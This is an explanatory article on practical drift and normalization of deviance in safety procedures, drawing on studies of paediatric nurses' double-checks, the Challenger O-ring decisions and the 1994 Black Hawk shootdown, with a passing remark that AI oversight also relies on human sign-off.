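# Practical drift and normalization of deviance in safety procedures

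## Written rules, actual practice and the names for the gap

Organizations that do dangerous work have safety procedures, which are written rules for how someone must carry out a task or a check. Over months or years, the work can move away from the written rule, usually without anyone deciding that it should. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by examining past accidents, and two of their terms are now in general use. "Normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and "practical drift" from Scott Snook's work on two American helicopters that American fighter jets shot down over Iraq in 1994. The subject also matters for artificial intelligence, because many plans for using AI systems safely depend on a person who must approve what the system produces.

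On many children's wards, two nurses must check a drug before a child receives it. The second nurse should work independently, reading the prescription, looking at what the first nurse has prepared and reaching a separate conclusion. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) reports 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in the north of England, during which very few such checks were completed. Nurses usually did a "primed check", in which one holds up the bottle and names the drug and the dose, and a colleague says yes or no. Both names then go on the record. The paper describes this as "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and some thought a second check unnecessary when they knew both the drug and the child. One reasoned that the dose had not changed in three shifts,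 so if it was right before, it was still right.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports how nurses carried out a double-checking policy in practice. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they observed. Nurses gave 36 of those doses (1.0%) an independent check and 3,296 (92.5%) a primed one, and the remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none. The study found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors on those doses (the odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21). This result mostly reflects primed checks, and 36 independent checks are too few to settle whether independent checking works. When policy left the choice to nurses, errors were less likely on the doses they double-checked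 (an odds ratio of 0.71). Perhaps people do a check better when they have chosen to do it, though an observational study can't rule out other differences between those doses and the rest.

### What a signature records

Procedures pass on the experience of people who have met a hazard to people who have not. They also let colleagues predict one another, so each can work on the assumption that the others have done their part. A two-person check has a narrower purpose, which *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as catching errors that a single nurse might miss.

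A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, and work or an output may not go forward without it. It holds the work back until someone has checked it, and it establishes who is responsible for the result. If the person signs without checking, they are still responsible, but the work has gone forward unchecked. A nurse who recalculated the dose and a nurse who only glanced at the bottle leave the same initials in the same box, so anyone who later counts initials will conclude that the rule is being followed.

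Zhao and colleagues, who reviewed 14 studies of double-checking, warn that researchers often measure adherence by documentation, even though a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. They cite observational studies in which adherence ranges from roughly 50% of doses to almost 100%, and some of that spread probably comes from differences in how each study defined a check. They add that when two people check, each may leave responsibility to the other and pay less attention than someone working alone would.

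The people who sign also sometimes disagree about what their signatures confirm. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 hospital trusts in England, describes one trust with an ambiguous policy. The second signatory was meant to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought the second signature covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. The pump settings may therefore have gone unchecked even though the nurses believed they were following the policy.

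A nurse told Sutherland and colleagues that no law requires two nurses to check oral medicines, and that the children's service refused outright when staff asked whether it wanted to drop its own requirement for the second check. The researchers' interviews suggested that the policy met the organization's need for control more than any concern of the nurses. *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare* summarizes a general explanation from sociologists of institutions, that organizations may keep formal structures as "myths and ceremonies" because these make them look legitimate, whether or not they affect the work. This may be too cynical for a children's ward, where the managers presumably believed in the second check, but it helps explain why a rule can stay in place when few people follow it.

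### The vocabulary of the gap

Ergonomics, the study of how people and their working conditions fit together, uses two neutral terms: work-as-imagined is the job as rule-writers and managers picture it, and work-as-done is the job as people do it. In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the terms because they let an observer compare the two without calling one right and the other wrong. This matters because some departures from the official method are improvements, or at least look like improvements to the people who make them. One parent in the English study had struggled with a fiddly injection that never gave the right blood levels, until another family showed them how to dilute it. The parent knew this was not the approved method. Work-as-imagined is still needed, because anyone who wants to improve work has to imagine it first, as Hollnagel observes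 in *Can we ever imagine how work is done*.

A workaround is an informal way of getting a task done when the official way is blocked, slow or impractical. One of the English hospitals had a barcode system for matching the drug to the child. Wristband printers failed, spilt liquid medicine made labels unreadable, and other staff took the laptops for other jobs, so nurses overrode the scan and signed by hand. *Why digital health fails silently* argues that workarounds like these keep care going but also hide the weakness that made them necessary. Incident reports often record a workaround's failure, but not the many times it succeeded.

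Production pressure is the push to deliver more, sooner or more cheaply, which leaves less time for checks. The double-checks in the 2020 study took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses, and most were the quick, primed kind. Sutherland and colleagues describe nurses with four to eight patients each. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skipping a check or doing it less thoroughly may be a rational adaptation to such conditions, in line with what Erik Hollnagel named the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people must constantly balance the time and effort a task takes against the care it gets.

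### A moving threshold and a moving practice

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to accept as normal something that its own earlier standard counted as a warning. In *System Effects*, she applies it to the damaged rubber seals on Challenger and to the foam debris that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In both cases engineers found an anomaly, analysed it, judged it safe to fly and passed that judgment up to a formal review, which approved it. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the fault was no threat. NASA staff were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety by following all the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had been looking for a case of rule-breaking but found that the agency consistently followed its own decision structure. She concluded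 that the Challenger accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct.

Practical drift is Snook's term for the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook was a lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behaviour and had been a victim of friendly fire. In his account, the written rule stays the same while the work changes through small adjustments, each of which suits the people who make it.

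An invented example may help to distinguish these. A paper mill requires an engineer to review any pump that vibrates above the accepted level, 2 millimetres per second, before anyone restarts it. When a pump reads 2.5, the engineer reviews it, finds no damage and clears it. The next review then starts from 2.5, because the pump has run safely at that level. Four years later, every review has been carried out and signed honestly, but the threshold has moved and the pump runs at 5. A brewery has the same pump and rule, and its accepted level is still 2, but its practice has changed. The night shift needs the pump at four and the engineer does not arrive until eight, so the shift restarts it and the engineer signs in the morning.

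An inspector who compares one night's work at the brewery with the written rule will see the gap. At the mill, the same inspector would find perfect compliance, and could discover the problem only by asking what the limit was when the pump was new and what evidence supported each change to it. The brewery could enforce its rule, change the rule, or change the engineer's hours. Stricter enforcement would not help the mill, because the staff already follow the rule.

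Ordinary audits can also miss the brewery's problem if they check only the paperwork. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of a unit that makes radioactive drugs, found audits effective at identifying deviations but warned that they can have blind spots if they ignore the difference between work-as-done and work-as-imagined.

Popular usage often does not distinguish the two forms. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) explains Vaughan's idea with a driver who glances at a phone, comes to no harm and makes a habit of it, which is a case of practice departing from a rule. *The Normalization of Deviance*, a post on healthcare ethics, defines her term as how not following rules becomes normal at work. Columbia Magazine describes the deviations as departures from "safety protocols", though a few paragraphs earlier it reports that NASA followed its procedures. The wider sense is well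 established in medicine. *Adverse Moral Selection* credits an author named Banja with applying Vaughan's account to hospitals, where it covers serious departures from standards that persist for years, rarely out of malice.

Vaughan has sometimes spoken loosely. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, quotes her describing people who "far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety" without seeing it as deviant. Her example in the same passage is the shuttle's seals, which engineers had expected to suffer no damage by design, but which kept showing damage. The "rules" that NASA exceeded seem to be this original engineering expectation, which is a threshold, so the passage is compatible with her longer account even though its wording sounds like the brewery case.

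The distinction is clearer in the invented pump example than in most workplaces. In the English wards, practice mainly departed from the rule, since policy called for an independent check and nurses did something else. But if a new nurse learns from colleagues that "check" means a primed check, the ward's standard for an acceptable check has slipped too. The two processes can reinforce each other, but it is still useful to ask which contributed more in a given case.

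Sabotage, single lapses and openly repealed rules can resemble practical drift or normalization of deviance, but they are neither. A saboteur means to do harm, whereas the nurse with the bottle wants the child to get the right dose. A single lapse, such as a tired nurse forgetting the second check one night and doing it the next, doesn't change the ward's habits. When a rule is openly repealed, the written policy itself changes. Two of the 16 trusts in the infusion study explicitly permitted single checking of intravenous drugs, with exceptions such as specified high-risk drugs. Whether or not that was a good policy, it was a deliberate, written decision, and a nurse who checks alone as the policy allows is following the rules.

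### Turner and Perrow

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, anticipated both ideas in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters have an incubation period, in which events that do not fit accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Vaughan also uses the idea of incubation and sees hope in it, because a longer build-up gives people more chances to intervene.

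Those chances are much easier to see afterwards. Grotan (2011), in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, calls practical drift and normalization of deviance "powerful metaphors" for explaining organizational failure, but notes that the clues are much fuzzier for anyone studying an organization that has not had an accident. Investigators reconstruct the history of the shuttle that was lost, but rarely the histories of the many organizations whose practices moved just as far without harm. Case histories that explain how drift led to a disaster therefore can't be used to estimate how often it does.

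Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, took a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He explained accidents by a system's complexity and its coupling, which is how directly one part depends on another. A mismatch spreads at once in a tightly coupled system but can go unnoticed in a loosely coupled one. Perrow argued that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine in ways that nobody foresaw, however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because the system's structure makes them inevitable, and he thought that society should radically redesign some technologies or give them up.

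The kind of accident Perrow described can happen without drift, even when every threshold is where its designers put it and every operator is following the manual. If he is right about a given technology, watching for drift will not prevent such accidents. The second medicine check on a children's ward is, in his terms, loosely coupled. When it lapses, the medicine still arrives, the dose is usually right, and nothing signals that a safeguard has gone, so the habit of skipping it can form over years. Vaughan thought NASA's case was different from the accidents Perrow described. She argued that the origins of both shuttle losses were patterned and systemic, and that both might therefore have been prevented.

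## Challenger: how the standard for acceptable seal damage moved

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket after the joint's rubber seals failed. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find out why. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault to tests in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew. Engineers later found damaged seals on flight after flight, but NASA kept judging the shuttle fit to launch.

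### The joint and its two seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one (the tang) slotted into a fork-shaped rim on the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to close the gap between the rims, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary did not seal, the gas would reach the secondary ring, which would seal in the same way. Workers assembled these "field joints" at the launch site. A similar joint connected the motor to its nozzle.

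Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, designed and built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The company borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket. In the Titan joint, tightly fitting insulation held back the gas, but the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them and had to take the combustion pressure. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so the original standard allowed no damage.

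### A rating that changed only on paper

In 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case was strong enough, but the joint opened under pressure. Engineers had calculated that the tang and clevis would bend towards each other and squeeze the rings tighter. Instead the two parts bent apart, widening the gap at the primary ring by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this "joint rotation" would cause serious trouble and scheduled no further tests of it.

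Some Marshall engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his branch chief signed. The 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, and officials at one thought NASA expected more of the ring than its design allowed.

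In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. According to the entry recording this rating, nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum, because joint rotation might by then have lifted the secondary ring off its seat. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, said after reading the entry that he would call the joint a plain Criticality 1.

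Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. The erosion was 0.053 inches deep, the deepest ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

After more tests, Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup and removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. NASA's rules required flight systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters approved one on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers said in interviews that headquarters did this so the launch could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied any connection and recalled that everyone thought the boosters were among the least worrying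 parts of the program.

The new rating had little effect on what people believed. Managers at Marshall still assumed that the secondary ring would work unless the parts' dimensions combined badly. Several documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the change. This was the reverse of practical drift, since the written rating became stricter while the working belief stayed the same.

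### The cycle of damage, review and acceptance

Vaughan breaks the normalization of seal damage into five repeating steps: a signal of danger, official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. Each safe return set the baseline for the next review.

On flight 41-B, in February 1984, hot gas eroded the primary O-rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a record. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that the company had not justified its confidence in a degraded ring. The record nevertheless listed the erosion as no constraint on future launches, and the top-level review approved the next flight "accepting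 the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The accepted damage had risen from zero to 0.090 inches, about 5% less than the ring in the test had lost.

Part of the damage came from a safety check in which technicians pumped air between the two rings before a flight to confirm that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the ring as a concentrated jet. Engineers had found only one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of the missions had one. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Rogers Commission that they had known about this effect. They kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the rings could seal.

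Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet. In two field joints, gas blew past the primary rings before they had sealed, which engineers called "blow-by", and left jet-black soot in the grease behind them. Heat also reached a secondary ring for the first time. Blow-by eroded a ring much faster than a jet of gas striking one that had already sealed. Thiokol recognized in its review that cold made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could suffer the same damage. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", partly because the damage was consistent with the erosion already on record and partly because the joints had a secondary ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting that ring as a backup two years earlier.

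In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's definition, this blocked a launch until somebody solved the problem or showed that it would not recur on that flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for the next flight and every one after it, six in a row before Challenger.

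The waivers were based on the view that the earlier leak check, at 100 pounds per square inch, had probably missed a faulty ring, and that a check at 200 would catch one. This was reasonable for one nozzle joint. But Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, asked Mulloy whether such a large failure of prediction should also have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joints. Another commissioner suggested that Mulloy had loosened his criteria for flight as the damage increased, and had waived the limit when the damage exceeded it. Mulloy agreed that this was true when the primary ring had not sealed.

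The constraint then disappeared from the paperwork. In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear problems open for more than six months, and Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the O-ring entries to be closed, although a task force was still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had meant to keep the entry open. As a result, the reviewers for Challenger's last flight had no open constraint to discuss or sign.

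### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan's first cause is that the people who worked on the joint at Thiokol and Marshall built a shared belief that its risk was acceptable. They disagreed for years over how far the joint opened, and were still planning a "referee" test to settle the question when Challenger was lost. But they took the starting assumptions for each new analysis from the last one that a review had approved. She also points out that the signals looked weaker at the time than they do in a list. Some were mixed, since several flights without seal damage might follow one with it. Others seemed unlikely to recur, as when Thiokol attributed the January 1985 damage to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By the summer of 1985, damage was so common that it had become routine.

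The second cause, the culture of production, was the set of pressures and habits in NASA, its contractors and the engineering profession that made it seem normal to keep flying with known flaws. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because of cost. By August 1985 the company's engineers had dozens of ideas for a better joint, but some would take years to introduce, so grounding the shuttle until the joint was fixed would have been an enormous step. The task force had eight to ten committed engineers and struggled to get help from other departments. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" Production pressure could affect these people without anyone ordering them to take a risk, because flying was the default and stopping needed a special justification.

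Vaughan calls the third cause structural secrecy, meaning that division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. NASA's readiness reviews went from the contractor through Marshall and the program office in Houston to headquarters, and the material got shorter along the way. Thiokol's analysis of the cold January flight was 18 pages long at Marshall but had been reduced to a single chart, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached headquarters. Senior officials did not know about the launch constraint, and John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, later called the joint "the secret seal".

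This explanation is incomplete, because headquarters received a full briefing on 19 August 1985. Thiokol and Marshall listed every known case of erosion, called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the advice to keep flying made the information easy to accept.

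### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Ebeling heard that temperatures at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight. He called together Thiokol's engineers, including Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who feared that cold, stiff rings would be too slow to close the gap. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol had tested this the previous year by squeezing a ring between two metal plates and then drawing the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

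A teleconference between Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center began at about 8:45 that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, supported the engineers. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that the new rule might ground the shuttle until April.

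The Marshall side also argued on technical grounds that cold could not be the whole explanation, because a flight in October 1985 had suffered blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and covered a much larger arc, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol stayed off the line for about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other executive then made the decision. At about 11:00 Kilminster returned to the line, described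 the data as inconclusive and recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody did. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening the company was trying to prove that it was not ready. He did not notice the change until days afterwards. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The reversal decided the outcome because nobody had any flight data below 53°F, and missing data stops a launch only if the contractor has to show that it is safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that even with hindsight Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held.

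### What 24 safe flights could show

The 24 earlier flights Mulloy cited are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every flight independently carries the same chance, p, of losing the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. This is 79% if p is 1% and 29% if p is 5%, so an unbroken run would not be very surprising in either case. The highest loss rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)^24 = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%.

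So the record could not rule out a loss about once in every nine flights. The same calculation after 23 flights gives 12.2%, so the most recent safe return had lowered the limit by only half a percentage point. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to bring it below 1%. The calculation leaves out everything that engineers knew about the machine and treats all flights as alike. But on Challenger's final flight the joint was at 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so the earlier successes were even weaker evidence than 11.7% suggests. NASA was reluctant to reason this way at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an article on the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, quotes its former head of reliability as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

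The flight record contained better evidence about temperature, but the people on the call did not use it. They looked at a plot of the seven flights with damaged field joints, which formed a rough U shape between 53°F and 75°F and seemed to show no effect of cold. The plot left out the flights without damage, because the people who prepared it thought that those flights carried no information about temperature. When the Rogers Commission put them back, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about one in 300. (This is slightly generous to the temperature theory, since the dividing line comes from looking at the data.)

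Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the full data in 1989. They used 23 flights, leaving out one whose boosters had been lost at sea, and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. In *Challenger*, a teaching note on the paper, Cherry wonders whether the engineers would have seen the pattern even in the incomplete plot if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

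The 13% is much less certain than the finding that cold mattered. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the step from flights at 53–81°F to a launch at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation", and any model of the earlier flights has to assume how the trend continues below 53°F. But the managers were also extrapolating when they assumed that joints that had worked at 53°F would work at 31°F.

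### Near-misses that look like successes

Only one eroded ring had kept the gas from getting through the joint on flight 51-B. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure, and argue that organizations learn little from such events because they count them as successes. In their first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed clearly lower.

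A second experiment tested whether near-misses also change what people do next. Students earned money by operating a simulated rover from day to day, with estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that this group chose the riskier option more often. These students felt safer at the same odds of failure, without necessarily thinking the odds had improved.

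Students operating a simulated rover differ greatly from engineers who have studied a joint for years, so the experiments cannot show how large the effect was at NASA. It is also reasonable to feel somewhat safer after a safe return, because it is weak evidence that the risk is low. But the O-rings were never supposed to burn, so a burned ring is evidence of higher risk. That damage is more informative than the safe landing, and a reviewer who records only the landing leaves it out.

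Near-misses can make people more cautious as well as more complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments about hurricanes and oil drilling in which people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Flight 51-B could be seen either way. NASA treated the failed ring as a disaster that almost happened when it imposed the launch constraint, but it justified the waivers by the fact that the secondary ring had held and by an explanation for why the primary had not.

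### Did the managers know?

Many people close to the events blame the managers more than Vaughan does. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall", against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's wider verdict was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

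Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, gave the testimony that best supports this view. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly's memo to Lund, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* (1985), described flying "without fear of failure" as a mistaken position and warned that a field joint failure could kill the crew. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room on the night spoke in favour of launching. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz while Thiokol was off the line. He understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight below that. Reinartz acknowledged that he had decided not to tell the program manager in Houston about Thiokol's concerns.

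Vaughan replies that a manager who expected the seals to fail would have had every reason to wait, because a disaster would harm NASA and the manager far more than a delay. She regards the waivers as an official procedure that required a review and a stated rationale, not as a way to evade the rules. She argues that Marshall demanded quantitative evidence from Thiokol at the teleconference, as it always did, and that the engineers' case was weak by that standard. Boisjoly himself had accepted the earlier flights because he was comfortable as long as conditions stayed within past experience. She also points to Columbia, where later managers came to accept foam strikes in much the same way, which would be an odd coincidence if a few individuals had been the problem.

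This seems right about 1984 and most of 1985, when engineers and managers together signed off on more and more damage. It also fits the testimony of Mulloy and Hardy, who said they believed the secondary ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary. Nothing in the record suggests that either man expected to lose the shuttle, and the charge that managers knowingly sent the crew into a likely disaster is poorly supported.

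Her account is less convincing on two other points. NASA did not follow all of its own rules. Its reporting system required Marshall to take launch constraints to the program office in Houston, but the Rogers Commission found that this constraint never got there. The normalization of seal damage also does not fully explain the decision, made the night before, to launch. For two years the main argument for accepting damage had been that it fell within previous experience. Thiokol's engineers applied the same test to temperature when they asked NASA not to fly below 53°F, and a launch at 31°F plainly failed it. The standard had loosened a great deal by January 1986, but it still gave grounds for waiting, and managers at Marshall and Thiokol set it aside.

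## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: how practice left the written plan

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, and the crew of an airborne radar aircraft had been in contact with both the fighters and the helicopters. Nobody had updated the operations plan since 1991, and the people flying under it had settled into habits that it did not describe. At NASA, by contrast, formal reviews had raised the accepted level of seal damage flight by flight. Snook drew the idea of practical drift from the shootdown, but it explains only part of what happened.

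### Three units and their orders

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and 12 other countries set up Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq, and barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which Congress's audit agency, GAO, reviewed the military's investigations, F-15s had to enter this no-fly zone each day and finish searching it with radar for hostile aircraft before any other aircraft could enter. F-15 pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report it to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the radar aircraft who represented the director of air operations and could call off an attack.

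The radar aircraft, known as an AWACS, circled over Turkey with a crew of 19. One controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, a second took over while they were inside it, and a senior director supervised both. The crew also had to identify unknown aircraft and warn friendly ones of threats.

The Black Hawks belonged to an Army detachment in Turkey. They carried people and supplies to a coordination centre at Zakhu, a town about six miles inside the zone, and sometimes flew on to Kurdish villages. On entering the zone they should have changed their radio frequency and their identification code, the signal an aircraft sends back when another challenges it electronically. The Army helicopters and the Air Force fighters had separate chains of command that met only near the top of the task force.

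### The morning of 14 April

The helicopters reported entering the zone at 9:21 a.m., according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The first AWACS controller labelled them friendly on his screen. The helicopters were still using the code for flights outside the zone, but neither he nor the senior director corrected the crews or told them to change frequency. The helicopters landed at Zakhu, picked up 16 passengers and left at 9:54 for Irbil, 120 miles away.

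At 10:12 the helicopters flew into mountainous terrain and their radar returns faded. A surveillance officer noticed and sent a flashing arrow to the senior director's screen, but the director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute. The two F-15s entered the zone at 10:20. A minute later the second controller, who assumed that the helicopters had landed again, got permission to remove their symbols from the screens. Owskey (1996), in *Fratricide*, a US Army War College paper, points out that the symbols were the crew's only remaining visual reminder that the helicopters were there. His times for these events are about an hour later than those given here.

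At 10:22 the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low-flying aircraft 40 miles away, and the controller said he had nothing there. The pilot checked the aircraft's identity electronically in two modes. He got no reply in one mode and received a friendly reply for about a second in the other. When he reported the contact again at 20 miles, the controller saw something there too. The helicopters' friendly signals were now reappearing on the AWACS screens, but nobody told the pilots.

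The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at about 450 knots while they were doing about 130. By his own account, he looked at them for three or four seconds. He took them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", and later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. At 10:30 the lead pilot fired at one and the wingman at the other.

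### Four rules and four habits

The Airspace Control Order, the task force's rulebook for aircrews, barred all aircraft from entering the area before the fighters' sweep. But Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the Black Hawks flew to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception. This was sensible, since Zakhu was just inside the border and its staff presumably could not wait for the fighters every morning. Nobody told the F-15 pilots about the exception. Their daily schedule listed the Black Hawks with "as required" in place of times, so the pilots could know that helicopters might fly that day and still expect to be the first aircraft in.

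The general commanding the task force missed the problem because he flew with an F-16 squadron. F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, so the squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedules. The general saw these schedules at briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

Black Hawk pilots should have used identification code 42 over Turkey and 52 in the zone, but for almost two years they had used 42 in both places. New World Encyclopedia traces this to the daily orders, which came in two versions, one with the wrong code for the helicopter unit. If so, the pilots were following the only written instruction they had. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that nobody had advised them that the code was wrong. AWACS crews saw the wrong code many times and did not correct it, perhaps because they already knew whose helicopters they were. The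 error could matter only to someone trying to identify an unfamiliar aircraft, and F-15s rarely flew low enough to meet helicopters.

The wrong code may not have mattered even on the day of the shootdown. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed it for the missing reply in the first mode. GAO rejected this, citing a later Air Force analysis of the settings the lead pilot said he had used. According to that analysis, the equipment should have displayed a reply on several of his attempts, whatever code the helicopters were sending. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' signals at the same time, and investigators never established why the F-15s were not.

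Aircraft in the zone also had their own radio frequency, but the Black Hawks stayed on the frequency for traffic to and from the zone. The general testified that his staff had described this to him as a safety measure. Even on the zone's frequency, the F-15s and Black Hawks could not have talked unless the F-15 pilots switched their new jam-resistant radios to an ordinary mode, because the helicopters did not have the new radios. The Airspace Control Order instructed F-15 pilots to switch for several other types of aircraft, but did not list the Black Hawk.

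In this case some helicopter pilots did notice. They complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios after the shootdown.

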